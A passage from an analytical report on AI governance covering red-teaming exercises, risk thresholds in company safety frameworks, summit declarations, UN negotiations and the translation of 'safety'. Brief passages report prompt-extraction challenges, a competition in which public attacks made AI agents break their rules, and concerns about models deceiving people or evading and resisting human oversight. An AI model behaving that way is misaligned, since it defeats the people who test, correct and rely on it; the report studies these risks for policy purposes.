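IMDA solved some of these problems in its second challenge, in January 2026, by moving back towards computer security. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 testers from 14 countries trying to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, again in English and in regional languages. Success depended only on whether testers found the text, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was offensive. IMDA could also calculate the success rate per attempt, which was higher in regional languages for three of the four types of attack. The largest gap was 52.5% against 21.6% in English. Attacks that exploited social and cultural norms succeeded more often in English, at 37.6% against 26.3%. The applications were built for the challenge, so these rates may not hold for commercial products.

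### Whether the word is too broad

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared industry exercises with the research literature and found that exercises differed widely in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who took part and what decisions followed. It concluded that red-teaming is valuable as a broad idea, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting anyone. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likewise found that what counts as red-teaming "remains fuzzy", and noted that promoters of new AI products often mention that red-teamers tested them. A customer can't learn from such an announcement alone what the testers looked for or what they found.

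Chowdhury and colleagues defend a broad meaning of red-teaming because large laboratories test in private, where the people who build a model also decide what counts as a fault. The people the technology affects most are often better placed to identify harms, and they do not need computing skills to take part. The argument also applies to governments with little money. In the UNESCO podcast episode *Red teaming as a supervisory tool*, Chowdhury discusses methods that supervisory authorities can use with limited resources. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar all sent testers to the 2026 challenge in Singapore, and none of them has a frontier laboratory whose models it could inspect.

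Open participation can also find serious security faults, and it can draw more testers than a company could easily employ. In a 2025 competition described by Andy Zou and colleagues, members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 of those attempts made an agent break its rules.

These are good reasons to include more people, but they don't require calling everything those people do "red-teaming". Chowdhury and colleagues themselves call public red-teaming a form of "structured public feedback", which more accurately describes what happened in Singapore in 2024. But companies have promised red-teaming, not structured public feedback, so an organisation that asks for access to a model probably has a better chance if it calls its work red-teaming.

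In November 2026 a committee of the World Internet Conference adopted a definition of red-teaming that falls between simulated attack and general testing. Its report distinguishes safety evaluation, which assesses a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and impacts, from red-teaming, in which "dedicated individuals or teams" actively search for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. The definition does not restrict the kind of fault or require technical qualifications, so trained volunteers could qualify. It excludes a questionnaire that a program runs automatically, and probably a user who finds a fault by chance.

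### A public weekend and a month of expert testing

Suppose a company is about to release a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. At a university, 300 members of the public spend two days testing it through an ordinary chat window. They choose their own topics, and the organisers publish a summary. Separately, four outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity spend a month testing the model with full access to its weights and internal activations. They play a small group that wants to make a pathogen, and they report only to the company. The company could truthfully call either exercise red-teaming.

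| Text | Two-day public exercise | Month of expert testing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Meets the definition if the event is structured | Meets the definition |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Contributes to external testing, but is only one method | Same, and the company should also publish the results |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Probably not enough, because few visitors will test for severe and novel threats | Covers external red-teaming for one threat; the company must still test internally |
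| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not enough, because it follows no standard protocol and does not focus on systemic risks | Counts for the pathogen risk if the testers use state-of-the-art protocols and the company documents the work; other systemic risks remain |
| Resolution 78/265, paragraph 6(b) | Consistent with it, as testing before deployment | Consistent with it |
| Resolution 78/265, paragraph 6(c) | Partly fits, since users can report faults, but only for two days | Fits poorly, because other users have no way to report anything |
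| UNESCO playbook, 2025 | Public red-teaming | Expert red-teaming |

Only the Act creates a duty for the company. The Assembly addressed paragraphs 6(b) and 6(c) mainly to states, so at most a government could cite these exercises as something it had encouraged.

The two exercises would also find different faults. If a fault appears in a share p of ordinary conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

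chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the visitors hold ten conversations each, 3,000 in total, and the model gives a sexist answer in one conversation out of 1,000. The chance that at least one visitor sees such an answer is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The four specialists would probably never see one, because they spend the month asking about pathogens.

Having many visitors does not help find a weakness that takes two weeks of expert work to exploit. The chance of finding it is close to zero in any single conversation and still very small over 3,000 conversations. Even if a visitor obtained dangerous instructions, he might not know whether they would work.

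If the company can run only one exercise, the Act gives it a reason to choose the specialists, because their work counts towards a legal duty and the public weekend probably does not. That is the right priority for pathogens, but if most of the company's customers are schools, visitors to the public weekend would have found the faults that pupils are likely to meet.

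## Risk thresholds: from a planned common limit to limits set by companies

Red-teaming and other tests can show what a model can do, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned to identify such thresholds together. They have not agreed on any, and AI companies have set most of the thresholds in use today for themselves. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law only select models for closer scrutiny.

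### Tolerable risk in aviation, nuclear power and AI

In older safety-critical industries, regulators and companies decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate, then compare that limit with an estimate of the actual risk. Both figures combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

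Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable if the chance of death is above one in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

These limits depend on moral judgements as well as engineering. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits on annual probability ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. But even a debatable limit is useful, because outsiders can see when someone relaxes it.

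Nobody can estimate with similar confidence how likely a model is to help someone carry out a biological attack. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know most about the models, and governments, who know most about the people who might misuse them. Companies have therefore mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards, instead of limits on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider this reasonable for now, but want companies to derive the capability levels from an explicit limit on risk.

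Capability is an imperfect substitute because risk also depends on the world outside the model, which capability thresholds often neglect, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A simple calculation shows the problem:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. With five attempts a year, the model causes 5 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 50 extra deaths a year on average. With 50 attempts a year, it causes 500, although its capabilities are the same.

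### Two kinds of threshold at Seoul

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement, ministers acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They intended to share this role with companies, academics and others. Paragraph 1.3 gives meaningfully helping non-state actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons as one example of a capability that could pose severe risks. Paragraph 1.4 adds the ability or tendency to evade human oversight.

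In paragraph W3, the ministers turned this role into a plan to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. The wording is very cautious, since even complete success would have produced only proposals for governments to discuss and would not have required developers to do anything.

The companies had promised more the day before in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They would also explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close their models came to them. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they committed "not to develop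 or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out by the Paris summit.

The phrase "would be deemed" does not specify who decides. In practice, the company decides, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Companies could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. But according to a note at the end of the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

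The ministers' thresholds are for risk that would be "severe" without safeguards, whereas companies can judge whether the risk remaining with safeguards is "intolerable". For example, a model might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but have filters that block almost every such request. It would cross the ministers' kind of threshold because the risk would be severe without the filters, but it may still be below the company's limit because paragraph IV of the commitments lets the company compare the remaining risk with its threshold. The ministers' thresholds would therefore have identified which models need safeguards, and left companies to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

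Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described this division accurately in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said companies would set thresholds beyond which they "won't release their models", and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* blurred the distinction, reporting that the countries would set "red lines" and identify when risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards. This wording is closer to the companies' commitments than to the ministers' statement.

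### What happened to the plan in Paris

The statement adopted in Paris in February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan in W3. Its signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but no common thresholds had emerged since. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is a slight exaggeration, since the statement does call for "safe" AI, but the priorities had clearly changed. France wanted to promote investment and adoption, and most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

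The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

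The lack of thresholds would be consistent with the British complaint, but the government did not mention thresholds and said it agreed with much of the declaration. The two refusals alone also cannot explain why the plan lapsed, because the text that the other countries signed had no thresholds.

### What the companies published

The companies did more than the governments, though many acted late or only in part. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported soon after the Paris summit that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise.

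Four more companies had joined by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025, twelve of the 20 had published a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on users' devices. The six included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. In July 2026, two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

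*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. None of the companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, the basic form of a threshold in those industries.

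The frameworks also disagree about what counts as severe.

| Company | What its threshold refers to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How probable such harm may be |
| xAI | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Any tolerance for loss of control |
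| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | What happens if a rival's model enables it too |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Rising capability levels, each with its own safeguards | Most of the safeguards for the highest levels |

A cyber-attack on a power grid that did $20 billion of damage would be well above xAI's figure and well below OpenAI's. Some thresholds are more precise. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is reached when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. But none of the frameworks has a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. This makes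 it hard to make the assessment that the Seoul commitments say should be possible.

The scores should be read with some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The nuclear industry is also a rather demanding comparison for a field that is a few years old. However, a company that adopted the best provisions already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so the lack of established methods only partly explains the low scores.

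The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on wider evidence, including a survey. Grades for the companies' safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues rank it below, but both assessments criticise the lack of measurable thresholds.

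### Revision under competition

A company can also change its own threshold when it wants to. In a 2025 revision, Google DeepMind replaced "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research with a phrase that has no number. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they acknowledge that some may reflect lessons learned and that internal practice may not have changed.

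Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a capability level, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. The version of February 2026 dropped this unilateral commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that version the most significant update so far.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but found uncertain results a weak basis for persuading other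 companies or governments to act.

Anthropic's other reasons concerned what one company can achieve alone. It wrote that governments had moved slowly and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. One such safeguard was protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

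Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. This change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Anthropic has a partial defence, because the Seoul commitments allow companies' "approaches" to evolve if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic gave such an explanation. But this provision probably does not allow a company to give up the promise itself.

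By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

Governments have begun to rely on companies' frameworks. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague threshold is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fine may discourage developers from making their thresholds precise enough to be useful.

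### New proposals for common limits

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour that should be banned in all cases, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. Red lines are easier to state than risk thresholds because they do not require an estimate of probability. They are also less useful for many decisions about releasing a model, because whether to release a model that can help with both vaccines and pathogens is a question of degree. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

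The Paris Call of November 2026 does not set a common risk threshold either. In the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a good reason to set common limits. They promise outside testing "where appropriate", but set no level of risk at which testing becomes compulsory or a release must stop. In Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Macron described the priorities of the Paris talks as independent public assessments, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

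Stanciuc reports that the companies that signed also promised shutdown mechanisms. These are valuable in an emergency, but they don't determine when a company must use them. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so even a strict common limit in this text would have left out much of frontier AI development.

In the latest proposal, made on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options.

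Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, since a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and add further skills afterwards. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the measure, but not to setting a common limit.

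OpenAI's proposal resembles the plan in W3, except that companies would make the agreement and the limit would apply to general capability instead of particular dangers. Such a limit might work better for a model becoming too powerful to control than for a much weaker model helping to make a weapon. Someone would also have to judge whether a competitor's safeguards were adequate. The Future of Life Institute had already found this gap in the companies' earlier calls for a conditional pause, which did not define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

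### Misunderstanding or choice

One explanation for the missing common limit is that the meaning of "threshold" drifted as the word passed from engineers to AI developers to diplomats. It may have become so loose that nobody noticed the ministers had agreed to very little.

The governments seem to have understood the term quite well. The ministers listed capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and deployment contexts as criteria for assessing risk, much the same factors that specialists use. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British government had recommended risk thresholds to companies in its 2023 paper on frontier AI safety. Donelan described the two kinds of threshold more precisely than most of the press coverage did.

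A better excuse is that the task was too difficult. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and connecting it to capabilities. That largely explains why governments did not agree on a probability, but not why they produced no shared list of dangerous capability levels, which was also part of W3. Companies had begun publishing such levels in 2023, and the ministers had already named two areas to start with.

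Governments therefore more likely let the plan lapse because their priorities changed. The French hosts preferred to talk about opportunities, and by the time of the Paris summit both Britain and the United States had new governments. Leaving the matter to companies was also easy, because leaders had already recognised developers' "particular responsibility" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Governments may not have dropped the plan deliberately, since a plan can also lapse when nobody takes charge of it.

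The term's meaning did drift in the companies' documents. Koessler and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds. A reader who knew the term from aviation could think that OpenAI had set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. But the companies made this change fairly openly, and the Seoul commitments expressly allowed it. The change explains why the companies' thresholds are hard to compare with those in other industries, but it doesn't explain why states set no thresholds.

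### Who should set the limit

The best argument for company-set thresholds is that developers know their models better than anyone else and can act faster than a legislature. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, four months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. A statute could not change that often, and a fixed limit based on today's poor tests might soon be wrong.

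The main argument against letting companies set their own limits is that a company gains from releasing a model while most of the harm would fall on other people. The company also estimates the risk that it then compares with its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold can create an incentive to underestimate the risk. Setting the limit in advance reduces the temptation to decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable, but only if the company can't simply change the limit when a model reaches it.

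Thresholds that depend on competitors make this worse. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each allows itself to raise the risk of a biological attack by 10% above the level its predecessors created. All five keep to their limits, but together they raise the risk by about 61% (1.1^5 − 1). A company that refused to take part would lose customers and prevent only a small share of the increase. Anthropic's explanation for its revision is therefore understandable, but also a strong reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit.

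Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. A regulator could set that level and still draw on companies' knowledge by leaving them to work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep a model below it. The regulator would need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make its own. While those estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would not base release decisions on them alone. When a threshold is crossed, the company could instead have to notify the regulator or allow further testing by outsiders.

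## How negotiation and translation alter a term

Governments rarely explain why they dropped a plan, such as the common risk thresholds, or removed a technical term from a text. Few earlier drafts are public, but one from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is, because the EU circulated the declaration to its member states before endorsing it.

### The New Delhi Declaration in draft

By 15 January, the European Commission was preparing to enter talks on the AI Impact Summit declaration (Council of the European Union, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). On 10 February, the Council's secretariat sent delegations a version marked "revised" (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade has the adopted text on its website (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

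| Subject | Draft of 10 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears | No change |
| Security | A section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" | No change |
| Risk | The word does not appear | No change |
| Testing | The word does not appear; "benchmarks" are among the resources of a voluntary platform, the Trusted AI Commons | No change |

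The section on secure AI matches the draft word for word. Elsewhere, the drafters corrected some spelling and grammar and added the list of endorsers. An intermediate copy of 13 February, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), keeps the draft's misspelling "complimentarily".

India delayed the release by a day, to 21 February, and used the time to collect signatures. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* quotes the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as saying that he had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later total of 91.

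If anyone removed "safety" from the text, they did so before 10 February. The word "revised" implies at least one earlier version, and only that version could show whether India never included the term or included it and another government objected.

One phrase, "the potential security aspects", does look like the result of editing. The participants note that it remains important to understand these aspects, but don't specify what they are aspects of. "Risks" would be the more natural noun, and "aspects" is so vague that somebody may have substituted it. But the phrase could equally be unrevised wording from the first draft.

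The host's priorities are easier to document. India organised the summit around seven pillars, including skills, access to computing and energy efficiency, and the declaration follows them section by section. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety as the organising idea towards adoption and development. The New Delhi promises about evaluation were in the separate company commitments.

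These priorities also suited the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris and had since removed "safety" from its institute's name. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She may be right about why the United States signed, but China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine signed too, and most governments have no reason to refuse a text that requires so little.

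Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the 2025 Paris statement dated 30 January, twelve days before the final version was adopted, and reported that the draft barely mentioned the risks of AI. As in New Delhi, the emphasis on opportunities was therefore in place well before the leaders met.

Some journalists put the word "safe" back when they summarised the draft. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described it as ensuring that AI is "safe and trustworthy", although the drafters had written "secure" instead of "safe". Anyone who read only the summary could think that the draft had kept the safety language of Bletchley and Seoul.

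### From the panel's report to the co-chairs' summary

The events of July 2026 allow a second comparison. On 1 July, the UN's scientific panel reported that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. Five days later, states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the two-day meeting had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries.

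The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in about 175 words.

| The panel's term or concern | What became of it in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Survived, with particular attention to children |
| Risk | Survived as one general mention of "risks", plus "AI-related harms" to children |
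| Concentration of frontier capacity in a few countries and companies | Replaced by "persistent divides" in computing power, data, skills and institutions |
| Human oversight | Disappeared |
| Retaining control over autonomous systems | Disappeared |
| Deception, meaning a system that misleads people about itself | Disappeared |

The co-chairs may still have recorded control or oversight elsewhere in the summary as subjects that some participants raised, but they did not include either among the points on which views were converging. The recurring themes that CADE lists for the whole document are also much like the four areas.

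People did use some of the missing words in Geneva. One of the four thematic discussions, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Panellists there complained that current safety systems often lack sufficient human oversight, according to eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries with digital trade. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had already called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported. Afterwards, he apparently did not think the participants agreed on this enough to list it.

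The Dialogue's mandate helps explain the choice. The General Assembly had fixed the subjects in August 2025, eleven months before the panel reported. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the purpose of the panel and the Dialogue as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. Delegations had been preparing on these subjects since January but had five days to read about control of autonomous systems.

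Oversight may also have survived in the co-chairs' phrase "technical and institutional capacity", which is broad enough to include it. Urvashi Aneja, who directs a research studio in Goa, told the meeting that "the lack of oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed AI divides. On this view, a ministry that cannot evaluate the systems it buys has the same kind of problem as one that cannot afford computing power. This is a sensible way to think about oversight in poorer countries, but it would not help a well-funded laboratory whose model resists correction, because the laboratory lacks a method for correcting it.

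At least one area of convergence, the fourth, did not depend on the debate. It begins with the point that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The introduction to the opening ceremony, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, had already included the line "No country can navigate this alone." Hardly anyone would dispute this point, so it could remain unchanged through two days of discussion.

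Other participants kept their own record. In its *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the Global Network Initiative tried to influence the official summary by listing points from the discussions that it thought the co-chairs should recognise, along with gaps it had noticed.

### How agreed language carries an ambiguity forward

Negotiators have a practical reason to reuse old phrases. If each of 193 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a new term, the chance that none would object would be 0.99^193, or about 14%. The true figure could be much higher, because states consult each other and often follow their region's position. But a phrase that all of them have already accepted is still much safer for a drafter who needs consensus.

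The General Assembly defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" in March 2024, in resolution 78/265. Two months later, in a policy paper published by the UK government, the leaders at Seoul welcomed that resolution by name and said it had "solidified the global understanding" of the need for safeguards. In 2025 the Assembly made the development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems one of the Dialogue's subjects, and in 2026 the organisers used the phrase as the title of a thematic discussion, according to a UN programme page.

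Each later text repeated the three adjectives, but the definition formally applies only to the first resolution. A delegate in Geneva could reasonably have used that definition, or used "safe" as an AI researcher would, without departing from the agreed text. Each repetition also makes it harder to ask for a definition, because a state that does so now seems to be reopening a settled question.

The same page lists "robust human oversight" as another subject of the Dialogue. The phrase does not specify whether people are to review decisions, judge the use of force or stop a system that resists, although "robust" makes it sound stricter than "human oversight" alone.

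Definitions can spread this way too. One study traced definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" through 896 papers and over 80 other documents, and found that most regulatory definitions derive from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The US Congress put nearly the same words into a 2020 statute, which Biden's order relied on. In 2023 the OECD changed "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones and added that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both follow the newer version.

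The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques. The final Act dropped the list. According to its preamble, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations to ensure legal certainty and wide acceptance. This is a good reason to borrow a definition, since a company that sells in many countries can then use one test for all of them.

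Everyone who borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system also inherits its gaps. The definition does not make clear where a model ends and the system around it begins. California's SB 53 confuses the two by applying the OECD's description of a system to a model. It defines an AI *model* as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

If a developer replaces the filter around a chatbot but leaves the trained model untouched, engineers would say that the system has changed but the model has not. Under California's wording, one could argue that the filter is part of the "model", and that a large enough change to it requires a new transparency report. However, the law's definition of a frontier model refers to training, which suggests that the filter is not part of the model. The boundary matters even more under the AI Act, because the provider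 of a general-purpose model has different duties from the provider of a system built on it.

### The vote of November 2026

Reusing agreed language does not guarantee agreement. In November 2026 Russia brought a draft on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes all member states. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

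The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant reported it while it was still 24 November in New York.

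The draft had 13 paragraphs and left out military uses. Kommersant reported that one paragraph calls for the respect, protection and promotion of human rights and fundamental freedoms at every stage of an AI system's life. The Assembly had adopted a nearly identical sentence by consensus in resolution 78/265, which the United States led. The co-chairs of the Dialogue used much the same words for their third area of convergence. The 57 opponents therefore voted against a text containing language most of them had already accepted.

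The stated objections to the draft were mostly procedural, according to EconoTimes. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States came closest to objecting to the wording, because it thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

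Some other states also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but wanted states to respect the mandates of the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, a sponsor of the 2024 resolution, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Russia denied that its draft would duplicate existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions.

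None of the reported speakers disputed the meaning of "safe", "control" or "oversight". The vote is good evidence that states disagree about who should lead the UN's discussion of AI, but very weak evidence that they disagree about terms. Kommersant reported that the plenary would consider the draft in December, and the draft becomes a resolution only if the Assembly adopts it there.

### One word for safety and security

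The UN issues its resolutions in six official languages. Delegates usually negotiate in English, and UN translators then have to express distinctions that may not exist in the other languages.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*, which makes "safe, secure and trustworthy" hard to translate. Wang's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026), a reposted China News Service report, gives the Chinese title of the 2024 resolution, which uses *anquan*, *kekao* and *zhide xinlai*, or roughly "safe, reliable and worthy of trust". The translators apparently used *anquan* for "safe" and needed a different second adjective. But "reliable" is also one of the nine qualities in the resolution's definition, and *kekao* is the ordinary Chinese word for it. A Chinese reader could therefore mistake one of the three terms being defined for part of its own definition.

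The Chinese cybersecurity standards committee that published China's AI Safety Governance Framework translates *anquan* as "security" in its own name and as "safety" in the framework's title. The word's two meanings may help explain why the framework covers stolen data and weapons knowledge alongside systems that escape control. This scope looks like a broadening of "safety" in English, but it may simply reflect the normal range of the Chinese word.

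Translators can distinguish safety from security if they have to. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs to separate reactor accidents from theft and sabotage, so in Chinese it uses *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. In Russian it adds an adjective and calls nuclear security "physical nuclear safety". But such conventions need an organisation to enforce them. The Chinese government used *anquan* for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016.

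No comparable convention has taken hold for AI. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English-speaking critics saw an important change of priorities. A translator who uses *anquan* or *bezopasnost* for both words would give the institute the same name before and after the change.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, that are difficult to use consistently. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security. The French title of the 2024 resolution follows this pattern, using *sûrs* for "safe" and *sécurisés* for "secure". However, Canada translates "safety" as *sécurité* in the French name of its AI Safety Institute, and France uses the same word in the name of its own counterpart. French speakers therefore cannot tell from *sécurité* alone whether a text is about accidents or attacks.

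### What "control" becomes in other languages

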